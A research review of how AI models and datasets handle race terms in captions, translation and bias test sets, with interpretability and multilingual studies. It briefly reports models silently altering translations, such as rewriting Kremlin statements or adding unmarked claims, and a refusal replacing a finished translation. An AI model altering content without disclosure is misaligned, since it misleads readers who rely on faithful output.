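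The "unclear" option made a large difference, because the program used it for more than half of the people in LAION-400M. The program also used it more often than the human labellers did. White was the largest named group, at about 28%, roughly four times the share of the next largest, Black. In the FairFace test, by contrast, a model had to give a definite answer for every face.

### Brazilian categories on an American list

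The Brazilian census uses five categories of race or colour. In 2022, 45.3% of the population was *parda*, 43.5% White, 10.2% Black, 0.6% Indigenous and 0.4% *amarela* (literally "yellow"), which covers people of East Asian descent. FairFace's seven labels do not include *parda*, the largest group in Brazil.

*UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) presents a face-recognition test built from public videos of 5,103 elected Brazilian politicians, using the race or colour each had declared to the electoral authorities. The paper leaves *parda* in Portuguese throughout because "mixed-race" and "multiracial" would imply that a person has mixed ancestry, while the Brazilian category depends on appearance and social perception, and people declare it for themselves. Two people with the same ancestry, such as siblings, may legitimately choose different categories.

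The label "Latino Hispanic" doesn't solve the problem. If it covers everyone from Latin America, it puts nearly the whole Brazilian population in one category and hides the distinctions that the census records. If it covers only people with roots in Spanish-speaking countries, as official US definitions generally do, it leaves Brazilians out. A program that assigns labels by appearance will probably split *parda* people among Latino, Black, White and other labels, and nobody could recover the census categories from its totals.

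Adding *parda* to the list would help only partly, because a program could learn what people with a certain appearance usually declare, but not what a particular person would declare. Diano and colleagues warn that electoral quotas and public campaign funding may influence what politicians declare. This is a reason to read the records as declarations made in a political setting, but it doesn't make a stranger's guess more authoritative.

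The census terms are also awkward to translate for a caption. Borrowing *parda* counts as keeping the term, but most English readers won't know the word. The paper translates *amarela* as "yellow", which is accurate and clear in a table of census categories, but "a yellow woman" would be insulting in an English caption. "A woman of East Asian descent" would be better, although it turns a colour category into a statement about ancestry.

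*When AI Describes Race?* also found that existing models capture Brazilian racial categories poorly. Part of this may be a measurement problem, because a test that accepts only American labels would mark a correct answer of *parda* as wrong. Diano and colleagues used the census categories, which let them examine *parda* people separately. In the poorest-quality images, their face-recognition model identified White politicians best, and its results for Black and *parda* politicians were very similar.

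### What changes with the language

People who describe the same picture in different languages often mention different things. Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, compared human captions in seven languages and found that captions in any two languages had on average only 63% of their objects in common. An English, a French and a Chinese caption together mentioned 46% more objects than English captions alone. Captions by two models varied in the same way, though less. The study wasn't about race, but whether a caption mentions race could also vary by language.

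Anyone who repeats the comparison for race terms should count them in the original language. Ye and colleagues translated all the captions into English with GPT-4 before comparing them. Native speakers judged that the translations kept more than 98% of the important visual information, which is good enough for counting objects. But if GPT-4 turned a French *blanche* into "Caucasian", the comparison would wrongly attribute that word to the captioner.

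Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested how language affects the associations that models make with faces. They used three multilingual versions of CLIP, ten languages, and faces from the FairFace and PATA datasets. The models scored how well each face matched descriptions such as "a photo of a dishonest person", translated into each language. The faces were the same for every language, so any difference in scores between languages had to come from the text or from how the model processed it.

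To compare two groups, the team averaged how closely each group's faces matched a description. If the averages are *a* and *b*, the "skew" is the larger of |*a* − *b*| / |*b*| and |*a* − *b*| / |*a*|. The team then averaged the skew over all pairs of groups. For one model, NLLB-CLIP, the reported racial skew on FairFace for crime-related descriptions was 2.58 in English, 0.13 in Spanish and 17.27 in Finnish.

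Such large differences don't necessarily mean that the model is far more prejudiced in Finnish, because the formula divides by the smaller average and the skew becomes very large when that average is close to zero. Averages of 0.22 and 0.20 give a skew of 0.1, while averages of 0.021 and 0.001 give a skew of 20, although both pairs are 0.02 apart. Some results also differ between the paper's discussion and its table. The discussion gives NLLB-CLIP's racial skew for crime in Hindi as 3.86, but the table gives 3.03 for crime and lists 3.86 under warmth and trustworthiness. The figures are a reason to test each language separately, but they aren't reliable enough to rank the languages.

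The published version of the study adds a fourth model, SigLIP-2, which its developers had adjusted to reduce bias. Al Sahili and colleagues report that it still carried crime associations from English into other languages, and strengthened them in languages with few training captions, such as Xhosa.

The test used the same American racial categories in every language. PATA's five labels include "Caucasian" but none for Middle Eastern or Southeast Asian people. Al Sahili and colleagues acknowledge that both collections reflect North American ideas of race and may not fit how people elsewhere classify each other. They also describe FairFace's labels as self-identified, although annotators assigned them. They had another model translate the descriptions, some of which contain race terms such as "a white man", and checked only a few of the translations. If a translation changed the race term,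 the test would have measured the effect of a different word as well as a different language.

### Whether a caption should name race

A sighted reader can form an impression of the likely race of people in a photograph even if the caption doesn't mention it, but a blind reader may have only the caption. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which some blind people and people with low vision wanted descriptions to include race in certain contexts. Race would be relevant, for example, in a news photograph of a civil rights march or of a town's first Black mayor. Describing the march only as "a group of people holding signs" would leave out why the newspaper printed the picture.

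*Automatic Image Descriptions*, a Brazilian study, examined how ChatGPT and Gemini described seven images that contained markers of identity. The descriptions were coherent, but some left identity markers out, used generic language or relied on stereotypes. The sample is too small to show how often this happens, but the results suggest that leaving out identity isn't neutral for readers who depend on the text.

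The main objection is that a caption can be wrong about the person. Zhao and colleagues point out that a label based on appearance may differ from how someone identifies, and the models in the FairFace test often failed even to match other people's impressions. A blind reader is unlikely to notice the error. A caption such as "a Latino man" also doesn't show that the model may have been choosing between three labels, or that it might have chosen another if the photograph had been cropped differently.

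The reader of a caption wants the same impression of how someone looks that a sighted person would get. The person in the photograph may care more about who they are, and may not want a program to decide that for them. A caption could serve both by describing visible features, such as "a woman with dark brown skin and short curly hair", without assigning her to a group. This works only if the model does it for everyone. If it describes dark skin but never light skin, as Llama's word list suggests may happen, it still treats White people as the default.

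Labelling a whole collection raises a different question, because the labels may never be used to describe an individual to anyone. Girrbach and colleagues needed race labels to measure how LAION-400M portrays each group. They found that people labelled Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the collection would predict, and people labelled Black about one and a half times as often.

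A few random mistakes do little harm to statistics of this kind, but mistakes that depend on the setting are more serious. If the program is more likely to recognise a Middle Eastern man in a photograph of soldiers than in one of office workers, the association with crime-related words may look stronger than it is. Making the labels easy to use is also risky, because a program that can audit a photograph collection could also help a railway company sort passengers by "ethnic origin", as in the Renfe tender. Girrbach and colleagues release the race labels and the program that produces them only on request, under conditions that forbid surveillance and profiling.

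They also recommend that people who appear in future collections identify themselves where possible. That isn't practical for hundreds of millions of pictures already on the web, but captions can often use information beside the photograph. If an article says that its subject is Roma, the caption can say so without the model guessing from her face. A Brazilian politician's electoral record may give a declared category, though the caption writer would still have to decide whether the category is relevant to the story.

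## Why models make these changes

Four causes could lead a model to write "European" for "White", or to drop a race term. "European" and "White" may have appeared in similar contexts in its training text. The model may process other languages partly through English. Its developers may have trained it, for safety reasons, to favour some names for groups over others. Or the target language may have no equivalent term. Nobody appears to have traced a changed race term in a translation to any of these causes, so the evidence comes from research on related questions.

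### Finding race terms inside a model

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Shiyue Hu, Ruizhe Li and Yanjun Gao searched three small open models for the parts that respond to race. The models were Qwen2.5-7B from China, Mistral-7B from France and Llama-3.1-8B from the United States.

The first step used a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal numbers instead of on the text. The researchers gave each model sentences about racial groups and averaged the numbers in its last layer to get one vector *h* per sentence. For each group, the probe learned a vector *w* and a constant *b*, and scored a sentence as *w·h* + *b*. Softmax then turned the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The vector *w* is the group's direction, and the further *h* lies along it, the higher the probability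 that the probe gives to that group.

The team then searched for neurons that push the model's numbers in that direction. A neuron is a small unit that adds a fixed vector *v* to the model's running total, multiplied by an activation *a* that depends on the text. For every neuron in the last four layers, the team calculated the cosine similarity between *v* and *w*, which is highest when the two point the same way, and took the 20 neurons with the highest values.

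Finally, the team used a technique called the logit lens to read the neurons' output as words. In its last step, a model multiplies its internal numbers by a large matrix *U*, which gives a score to every entry in its vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's *v* alone by *U* shows which words that neuron makes more likely. The researchers read the top 20 entries for each neuron and kept the neuron only if those entries clearly fitted the group.

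They did this with two collections of text. ToxiGen contains machine-generated toxic statements about minorities, which the team sorted into Asian, Black, Latino and Native American categories. C-REACT contains sentences from hospital notes and has enough data on White, Black and Asian patients. The probes correctly classified 75% to 78% of the ToxiGen test sentences and 90% to 94% of the hospital sentences that stated race outright.

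The table gives some of the top words for neurons that the team found with those explicit hospital sentences.

| Model | Neurons for White | Neurons for Black |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dutch, French, Italian, German, EU | black, African, racist, Harlem, segregation |
| Mistral-7B | England, France, Switzerland, European | Black, Negro, African, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Llama-3.1-8B | White, white, and words for "white" in Chinese, Turkish and Vietnamese | African, negro, Mississippi, Jamaica, Caribbean |

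The best available evidence that a learned association could produce "European" for "White" comes from neurons in Qwen and Mistral. In both models, neurons close to the direction for White make European place names more likely, while Llama's only listed neuron for White makes the word "white" more likely. If the association matters in translation, Qwen and Mistral should write "European" for "White" more often than Llama does, which would be easy to check.

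However, the lists look tidier than the raw results because the team chose neurons by reading the words associated with them. The researchers judged that "England" and "Switzerland" fitted White, so the link with Europe partly reflects their own idea of the group. The unfiltered directions are much messier. The top words for Llama's White direction include "bread", "Josh" and "Marina". With ToxiGen, Qwen's Black direction produced fragments of computer code and unrelated Chinese words, but no racial term.

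"Negro" may appear in the lists because the models still connect Black people with a term that was once standard in American English and is now an obsolete category, or because lower-case *negro* is the ordinary Spanish word for "black". Llama's result may owe as much to Spanish as to old English texts, since the top words for its Black direction also include the Dutch *zwarte* and the Chinese 黑, which both mean "black". The Spanish explanation works less well for Mistral, whose direction for Black also produced "slavery". For Native Americans, all three models had neurons that favoured words such as "colonial".

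"Caucasian" doesn't appear in the word lists for any of the White neurons in the table. This is only weak evidence against a link, because models split some long words into pieces, and the logit lens would then show only those pieces.

### Why Russia appears among the words for White

When the team trained separate probes on hospital sentences that mentioned a country or language but not race, the directions for White produced "Russian" and "Russia" in all three models, along with "Moscow" or "Kremlin".

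These changes probably come from the hospital data. *C-REACT* (Bear Don't Walk, Pichon and colleagues, 2024) uses 17,281 sentences from the records of critical care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Four annotators marked direct mentions of race or ethnicity, and indirect ones such as "Pt speaks fluent Russian". Ten clinicians then assigned a race from the US federal categories to each sentence they thought contained enough information.

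A clinician who reads that a patient speaks Russian and chooses "White" is guessing, though in Boston the guess is probably right. The probe learned to reproduce such guesses. Hu, Li and Gao point out that Russian was the most common language among the White patients, which helped distinguish them from Black and Asian patients. Notes from a hospital with many Polish or Portuguese patients might have produced Warsaw or Lisbon instead. The European names in the table need a different explanation because they come from sentences that stated race, although some of those sentences may also have mentioned a country.

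Bear Don't Walk and colleagues warn that the categories are specific to the United States and that the notes contain a care provider's description of the patient, which may differ from the patient's own. They also publish the marked words separately from the clinicians' labels, so anyone who disagrees with labeling "Russian" as "White" can relabel the sentences and retrain the probe.

### What happened when the team changed the neurons

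A word list shows what a neuron could contribute, but not whether the model's answers depend on that neuron. To test this, Hu, Li and Gao gave the models hospital sentences with only indirect clues to the patient's race and asked them to choose White, Black or African American, or Asian. They then interfered with the neurons linked to each model's most common error.

During each run, the researchers multiplied positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5, so that the chosen neurons always made the words they usually promote less likely. The last column gives the results for neurons found with explicit race terms.

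| Model | Errors before the change | Most common error | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36 | White patient labelled Asian (27) | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | White patient labelled Black (16) | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 413 | White patient labelled Asian (395) | About 80% |

Llama had labelled 395 of 537 White patients Asian, so a correction rate of about 80% is a large effect. The original wrong label disappeared in all three models, but some of Mistral's and Llama's answers were still incorrect. Changing the neurons identified using countries and languages worked less well and left some of the original errors in place. The team suggests that many parts of a model respond to such clues, so other parts can compensate for the ones the researchers suppress.

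Stronger interference gave worse results. With a factor of 20 instead of 5, 63% of Qwen's answers named none of the three options, and higher factors pushed Mistral's answers towards "Asian". The percentages appear to be based on only 27 sentences for Qwen and 16 for Mistral.

Some of the failed answers look like substitutions. They began with "Russian", a nationality, or "Yellow", an obsolete category, instead of one of the options. This suggests that a model may fall back on such terms when something blocks the usual race term. But the researchers had severely disrupted these models, and a model may have copied "Russian" from a sentence about a Russian speaker.

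The experiment has other gaps. The paper reports no trial with randomly chosen neurons, which would show how much of the improvement came from these neurons in particular. The correct answer for all the common errors was White, so we can't tell from the results whether the same change would spoil correct answers about Asian patients. The name "Asian neuron" is also doubtful, because among patients whom Qwen labelled correctly, its neurons for Asian had a higher average activation for White patients (6.04) than for Asian patients (3.86).

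Hu, Li and Gao conclude that models spread racial concepts over many units, so editing a few units won't control the resulting bias. Their work makes it plausible that models learn a link between "White" and Europe, but they didn't test translation, so it doesn't show that the link changes any translated word.

### Associations in translated text

Sharkey provides some evidence from translation itself, though it concerns gender. In a short story by Nicole Krauss, a boy on a jetty tilts back his head. DeepL's German translation had him throw it back (*werfen*), but when Sharkey changed the boy to a girl, it had her lay it back (*legen*). In a German story, a son found it *selbstverständlich*, a matter of course, that his mother cooked for him at half past two in the morning. DeepL wrote that he "took it for granted". When the father cooked instead, DeepL wrote that the son thought it "completely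 natural".

Sharkey attributes such choices to the human translations DeepL learned from. This is reasonable, since nothing else in the text had changed, but Sharkey inferred it from a few sentences, without access to the training data.

Researchers can test this explanation directly if they train the model themselves. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) follows a model through training and uses the logit lens to compare candidate words in nine languages at successive stages. A second method identifies which components and which training data drive a prediction. Applying this to race terms could show whether training passages about White people in Europe make "European" a more likely translation of "White".

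### English as an intermediate language

Models can use English as an intermediate step when translating between two other languages, much as a person translating from Irish into Chinese may think of the English word first. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) examined the word "book" in translations from German and Russian into Chinese. In layers 16 to 26, the model's internal representations were closer to English than to the other languages. The similarity to English declined in the last layers, which produce the output. The paper presents this "bridge-translation" account as a hypothesis, and one common noun is a narrow basis for a general theory.

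*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measured how likely a model was to produce English at each layer while translating into other languages. When the model translated into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the probability of common English words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. When it translated into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic letters stayed at or below 10% until layer 23 and reached 97% at layer 33. But the source text in these examples was English, so some of the English inside the model may have come from the sentence it was translating.

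These readings come from the logit lens, which *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes as suggestive, not causal, evidence. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models form representations shared across several languages before they select an output language. What looks like English in the middle layers could instead be a shared concept whose nearest word is English.

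Using English as an intermediate step matters more when a model translates between two other languages than when it translates from English. Russian *kavkazskii* and Ukrainian *kavkazkyi* both mean "from the Caucasus", but a model that went through English could arrive at "Caucasian", take it in the racial sense, and write the Ukrainian word for a White person. The error would come from English, because Russian and Ukrainian both use separate words for the two meanings. This intermediate step can't easily explain why "White" becomes "European" in a translation from English, because the model already has the English word.

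*New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes translate through English or Chinese in those steps without being told to. According to the paper, this can distort the meaning, particularly when the intermediate language lacks an equivalent expression.

English can also affect a model's word choice when it isn't translating. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model that uses the French *cravate* (necktie) to mean a rope, because the English "tie" can mean either. In the same way, a model could use the French *caucasien* for a White person more freely than French writers do. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites an experiment by Rigouts Terryn and de Lhoneux in which 16% of the linguistic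 errors in French and Dutch texts by GPT-4 and two smaller models showed clear English influence.

*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were better at avoiding the style of translated text in Greek and Pashto than in Spanish and German, which have more training text. One suggested reason is that English patterns are harder to suppress in languages that resemble English. If this applies to vocabulary, models may be more likely to misuse *caucásico* in Spanish than its counterparts in Chinese or Japanese.

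### Sending texts through English and back

*Metrics for Cultural Semantic Integrity in LLMs* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to translate 483 texts in Russian and 483 in Lingala, a language spoken in Central Africa, into English and back. A second model converted each original and each back-translated text into a vector.

The first measure was the cosine similarity between each text and its returned version, which averaged 0.922 for Russian and 0.329 for Lingala. The second compared each text's 20 nearest neighbours before and after the round trip, dividing the number in both lists by the number in either. The median was 0.429 for Russian (12 of 20 neighbours kept) and 0.081 for Lingala (3 of 20).

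The paper interprets this as a collapse of meaning in Lingala under the influence of English. But the only returned "Lingala" text it prints is in Spanish. If GPT-4o-mini often returned the wrong language, the low scores are weak evidence of how English changes meaning. The Russian results don't have this obvious problem, but they don't show that English in particular is responsible either. The study sent no texts through any other language, and a round trip through Spanish might have done just as much damage.

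The measures would also be poor at detecting a changed race term, because each vector represents a whole text of at least 74 words. If *belaya* ("White") became *evropeika* ("European woman"), the similarity could still be close to 1.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) used a better design for testing cause and effect. It studied four models working as agents, which can use tools such as a translator, and either removed the translation tool or made the agent use it first on tasks in other languages. After the researchers adjusted for the length of the agents' work, removing the tool made answers in different languages agree less often, especially in models that relied heavily on English. Before that adjustment, removing it had seemed to help all four models. Translation therefore has benefits, even if it also introduces errors.

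Models told to reason in the language of the task did so less than 1% of the time, so a user who writes "don't go through English" can't assume that the instruction will work.

### Stereotypes that cross between languages

Other languages can also influence a model's English. In *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*, Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States, Russia, China and India how their societies viewed 30 social groups on 16 scales, such as poor to wealthy. After quality checks, the researchers kept the answers of 151 people. They then measured how strongly three models linked the same groups and traits in each country's language. For example, they gave GPT-3.5 two traits as possible themes for a story about a group and recorded which one the model chose.

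To separate the influences, the researchers fitted an equation in which a model's associations in one language are a weighted sum of the human stereotypes in all four languages, plus the associations of a model trained only on that language. They counted it as leakage if, for instance, Russian stereotypes helped predict the model's answers in Chinese.

Of the 36 possible leaks across the three models, 12 were significant, while chance alone would produce about two. Seven of the 12 were in GPT-3.5, where stereotypes leaked from English into each of the other languages. The team links this to stronger associations between Black people and the traits "poor" and "dominated" in Chinese and Hindi. But associations in English also shifted towards Russian and Hindi stereotypes, which would not happen if the model merely passed everything through English. For example, the English associations between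 Black people and the traits "confident" and "wealthy" grew stronger, apparently under the influence of Hindi.

The study measured traits, not names, so it doesn't show that an English race term replaces a Chinese one. Cao and colleagues also say they couldn't establish cause, because they had no way to retrain GPT-3.5 without one of the languages. Some of the mixing may already have happened in people's minds, since about 39% of the respondents in Russia, China and India used American social media.

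### Safety training

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its developers usually train it further on human judgements of its answers, so that it more often gives the kinds of answer people prefer. Part of this training aims to prevent hateful or harmful output. It could easily teach a model to avoid certain names for groups, and perhaps to avoid mentioning race at all.

Safety training would best explain changes towards a name that current style guides approve, such as ChatGPT's replacement of "Eskimo" with "Inuit". It would also explain why ChatGPT warned about "Gypsies" in English but not in Polish, if most of the training was in English. It is a poor explanation for "Negro" or for WeChat's slur, because such training should make both less likely. The case of "Caucasian" is less clear, because style guides reject the word, but the people who judge a model's answers may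 consider it more polite than "White", and a model could learn that preference from them.

Sharkey distinguishes biases in a model's training text from restrictions that developers add later. To test the restrictions, Sharkey asked ChatGPT for translations with a stated political slant, such as feminist or fascist. ChatGPT refused 14 of 33 requests in 2023, when it ran on GPT-4, but only 2 of 41 in 2025, when it ran on GPT-4o. A developer can therefore change this behaviour a good deal within two years, and an example from 2023 may not describe a model from 2026. But Sharkey's requests were unusual, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT refuses ordinary translation requests.

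DeepSeek translated a whole poem by the Taiwanese writer Tseng Kuei-hai, including its closing call to embrace democracy, but within seconds a refusal replaced the translation. The model could clearly do the translation, and a later check removed it. Such a check leaves an obvious gap, so it wouldn't explain a fluent sentence in which one race term has changed.

The GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide, reports in *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* that language models sometimes refused to translate mainstream articles, altered their tone or added comments. Models changed "Bidenomics" to "President Biden's economic policies", which could make an attack on Biden look neutral. In other cases, they rewrote Kremlin statements to condemn Putin, or added a sentence calling a Russian claim false without marking it as an addition.

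When a model replaces "Bidenomics" with a more respectful phrase without telling the reader, the change is much like replacing a disputed group name with an approved one. GDELT Project attributes at least the wholesale rewriting to training on human feedback or other safeguards. This may well be right, but the post doesn't include model names, prompts or counts, and none of its examples concerns race. Models also learn from news articles, where "US President Biden" often appears in place of a speaker's "Biden", so ordinary training text could explain some of the milder changes.

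### When the target language has no equivalent

Changes caused by the target language are the easiest to recognise, because human translators make them too. If competent translators also depart from the source when translating the same sentence, as they must with "racial justice" in German, the target language is probably the cause.

The lack of an exact equivalent explains few of the changes to "White", since many languages have an everyday word for it. It also can't explain why models translate "of color" as *farbig*, since German writers can borrow the English phrase. When there is no exact equivalent, the model has to choose an inadequate word, but the other causes may still influence which one it picks.

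### An experiment to tell the causes apart

The causes would produce different results, so one experiment could test them together. Researchers would need an open model, so that they could access its neurons, and the developer would have to supply versions saved just before and just after safety training. They would use the same sentences throughout, with terms for several racial groups, and change one thing at a time.

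| Cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned associations | Suppress the neurons that link White with Europe and, in a separate run, the same number of random neurons | "European" becomes rarer only in the first run |
| English as an intermediate language | Translate from Russian to Ukrainian directly, through English, and through a third language | Direct translations contain the same errors as those through English, but not those through the third language |
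| Safety training | Compare the versions from before and after it | The change appears or becomes more common only in the later version |
| No equivalent | Give the same sentences to human translators | The translators also depart from the source |

The first test would extend the work of Hu, Li and Gao to translation. It should compare Llama with Qwen or Mistral, because Llama's neuron for White had no obvious link with Europe. If Llama writes "European" as often as the other model does, the link is probably not the main cause.

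For the second test, the researchers can compare the model's direct translations with those from the forced routes, but they can't rely on telling it to avoid English. They could also alter the English-like signals in its middle layers to see whether the race term changes.

In the third test, a difference between the two versions might come from training the model to follow instructions or from training it to avoid harmful answers, because developers often do both at the same time. An intermediate version, trained to follow instructions but not yet for safety, would separate the two effects. If no such version exists, researchers could train one from the earlier model.

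The causes may also reinforce each other. Safety training could make "White" less likely, and a learned association could then make "European" the next choice. To detect this, the researchers would have to suppress the neurons in the versions from before and after safety training. If suppression has a much larger effect in the later version, the two causes are working together.

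## Race terms in translated tests for bias

Researchers often test whether a language model has learned racial stereotypes by giving it pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name. In one pair, the first sentence says that Black people aren't good at chess, and the second says the same about White people. If the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in well over half of several hundred pairs, it has probably learned some of the stereotypes. A bias test set is a collection of such pairs, or of questions built on the same principle.

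Most bias test sets are in English and concern the United States, so researchers elsewhere often translate them. In a test pair, only the group's name varies, so translating a race term loosely changes what the pair measures. For every race term, the translator has to decide whether to name the same group, name a local group that faces a similar stereotype, or discard the pair.

### From African Americans to Moroccans

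The chess example appears in *Dutch CrowS-Pairs*, an adaptation of an American set of 1,508 sentence pairs. Google Translate produced the first draft, and two native speakers reviewed it, paying particular attention to the stereotyped terms. The team discarded 45 pairs that were badly built or made little sense in the Netherlands, such as those about the Amish, leaving 1,463.

The table shows what happened to the groups in four pairs.

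| Groups in English | Groups in Dutch | Category in Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Asians, White people | Asians, White people | Race |
| African Americans, Caucasian Americans | Moroccans, Belgians | Nationality |
| Poor people, White people | Poor people, rich people | Socioeconomic status |
| A Muslim man, a Mormon man | A Muslim man, a Christian man | Religion |

In the English sentence in the second row, most Americans are afraid when African Americans approach them. In the Dutch version, most Dutch people are afraid of Moroccans. Dutch stereotypes about crime often target people of Moroccan descent, so the new sentence probably tests for a real prejudice. The same change would be a geographic substitution if a model made it in a news story without telling anyone. But the researchers made this change on purpose and published a note beside the pair, so readers can judge it.

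It is open to objection. The English pair compares a minority with the majority in the same country, while the Dutch pair compares two groups of outsiders, because Belgians are foreigners in the Netherlands. "Moroccans" in everyday Dutch also covers many people who were born in the Netherlands and hold Dutch passports, and filing the pair under nationality treats them as foreigners too. In other pairs, the team replaced "Mexican" with "Moroccan", so one Dutch group stands in for two American groups. The pair about fear leaves out Black Dutch people, many of whom have roots in Suriname or the Caribbean.

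Translators who kept the original group still had to choose a word for it. The published examples translate "White people" as *blanke mensen*. Many Dutch speakers now prefer *witte mensen*, because *wit* is the ordinary word for the colour, while *blank* can also suggest something clean or unblemished. The older term may suit a sentence meant to sound prejudiced, but a model could respond differently to the two.

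The paper doesn't report how many pairs changed category, but the totals give a minimum. The American set had 516 pairs about race and 159 about nationality, and the Dutch set has 475 and 173. Since the team removed pairs and added none, at least 14 must have moved into nationality from other categories. The real number may well be higher, because any nationality pair the team discarded or reclassified would offset one that moved in.

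### How a group's name affects the score

CrowS-Pairs was designed for models that guess hidden words in a sentence. The test hides the words that both sentences share, one at a time, and records the probability that the model gives to each correct word. If *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the shared words, a sentence's score is

log *P*(*u*₁ | all other words) + log *P*(*u*₂ | all other words) + …

The group's name isn't hidden, so its probability isn't included in the sum. But the model uses the name to predict each of the other words, so a stereotype raises the score by making those words more probable. The model's final result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, so 50 means no overall preference.

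BERTje, a Dutch model, scored 51.79 on race, which means it preferred the stereotyped sentence in 246 of the 475 pairs. If different group names had reversed its preference in nine of those 246 pairs, its score would have fallen below 50. A few of the translators' decisions about group names could therefore determine whether BERTje appears to lean towards racial stereotypes or slightly away from them.

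### Starting from stereotypes in Spain

*EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues, 2025) adapts another American test, BBQ, to Spain, in Spanish and Catalan. BBQ gives a model a short story about two people from different groups and then asks a question, such as which of them is bad at maths. In half of the test, the story doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". Choosing the person the stereotype is about counts towards its bias score.

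The team first checked whether each stereotype existed in Spain and whether it was about the same people there. It used research, news reports, statistics and a public survey, which collected 289 different stereotypes. The team considered machine translation too unreliable, so a translation graduate from Spain translated the material into Spanish and two other people reviewed it. A professional translator from Catalonia then produced the Catalan version.

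BBQ consists of story templates with slots for group names. The table shows what happened to the templates in five of the nine categories and overall.

| Category | Templates | Same groups | Groups changed or added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Disability | 25 | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| Religion | 25 | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Nationality | 25 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Race and ethnicity | 30 | 4 | 23 | 3 |
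| All nine categories | 234 | 145 | 68 | 21 |

Only four of the 30 race templates could keep their American groups, a smaller share than in any other category. The team removed just three, and most of the stereotypes exist in Spain too, but people there apply them to different or additional groups. A faithful translation of all 30 would have been fluent Spanish about groups that people in Spain don't necessarily stereotype in that way.

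The team also wrote 110 new templates, mostly for stereotypes that the survey had found and BBQ lacked. Survey respondents came disproportionately from majority groups, so the survey may have missed stereotypes that people outside a minority rarely notice. The rules for keeping a stereotype partly made up for this by requiring only two reports, instead of the usual three, if at least one came from somebody it had affected. The adaptation leaves out BBQ's sections on combinations such as race and gender, so it has no templates specifically about Roma women, for example.

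In their Spanish test set, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues kept only stereotypes about particular countries under nationality. They moved the others to race and ethnicity because some templates that named a nationality were really about an ethnic group. The Dutch team instead moved pairs from race to nationality. The "nationality" scores from the two sets therefore measure different things, even though both sets derive from American tests with a category of that name.

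### Writing the sentences in many languages

A translated test is limited by its American original even if the translators change many of the groups in it. In *SHADES*, Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) criticise early multilingual tests that only translated English sets, because the stereotypes may not exist where the other language is spoken. This criticism applies to human as well as machine translation, since even a flawless human translation of a sentence about the Amish would reveal little about prejudice in the Netherlands.

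They instead recruited 43 native and fluent speakers of 16 languages, who wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived. Contributors translated each one into English and from there into the other languages, then marked the regions where people would recognise it. This produced 304 stereotypes. Translators had to drop some details, such as "natural" in "natural blonde", because many languages have no common way to distinguish natural from dyed hair.

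SHADES has no fixed list of races. The first list of topics given to contributors included gender, age, appearance and profession, but not race or ethnicity. Contributors introduced racial and ethnic groups through the stereotypes they chose to write, and the final templates have separate slots for skin colour ("white people"), ethnicity ("Eastern Europeans") and region ("Chinese people"). This avoids imposing American categories on Uzbekistan or Brazil, but it makes coverage depend on which stereotypes contributors thought of, and gender stereotypes turned out to be by far the most widely shared.

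Translating through English carries the same risk for people as for models. A Hindi name for a group has to pass through English to reach Polish, and the Polish translator may not know what the Hindi word implies. Contributors discussed difficult cases together, but this helps only when someone notices that a case is difficult.

A poor choice of name could also affect the score more directly than in CrowS-Pairs. For models without chat training, Mitchell and colleagues take the opening words *B* that two sentences share and compare the parts that differ, *S* in the stereotype and *C* in the contrasting sentence:

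bias = log *P*(*S* | *B*) / |*S*| − log *P*(*C* | *B*) / |*C*|

|*S*| and |*C*| are the lengths of the two parts, counted in the word pieces the model uses. When the sentences differ only in the group, *S* and *C* are the groups' names, so the formula scores only the names. A rare name usually has a lower probability than a common one, regardless of the stereotype. If a translator used an unusual word for "White" in the contrasting sentence, the model could appear more biased against the other group only because the word was rare.

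### Keeping the American list

In their collection of about six million sentences in eight languages, Tan and colleagues instead kept the groups from an American list and translated the names. One Italian sentence about a Mexican child still uses *messicana* or *messicano*, whereas the Dutch translators might have written "Moroccan". The list also includes "Alaska Native" and "Native Hawaiian", which translators had to put into Hindi and Vietnamese.

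Two linguists worked on each language. The senior linguist worked out in advance which forms the grammar required, and the junior linguist translated the words, using dictionaries and looking up the vocabulary each community prefers. If a word had no equivalent, the junior linguist had to explain how the translation approximated it. The senior linguist then checked whether each choice was justified. This process left the choice of contested group names to two people per language, who may not have belonged to those groups.

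The team began with 300,752 English sentences but kept only 152,720 in the version aligned across all eight languages, because some words had no exactly matching form in at least one language. For example, the Hindi for "high-school dropout" is plural, while the other languages use a singular. The team has since prepared sentences in 18 more languages, including Russian, where its instruction to translate only the racial sense of "Caucasian" matters most.

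### When a model translates the test

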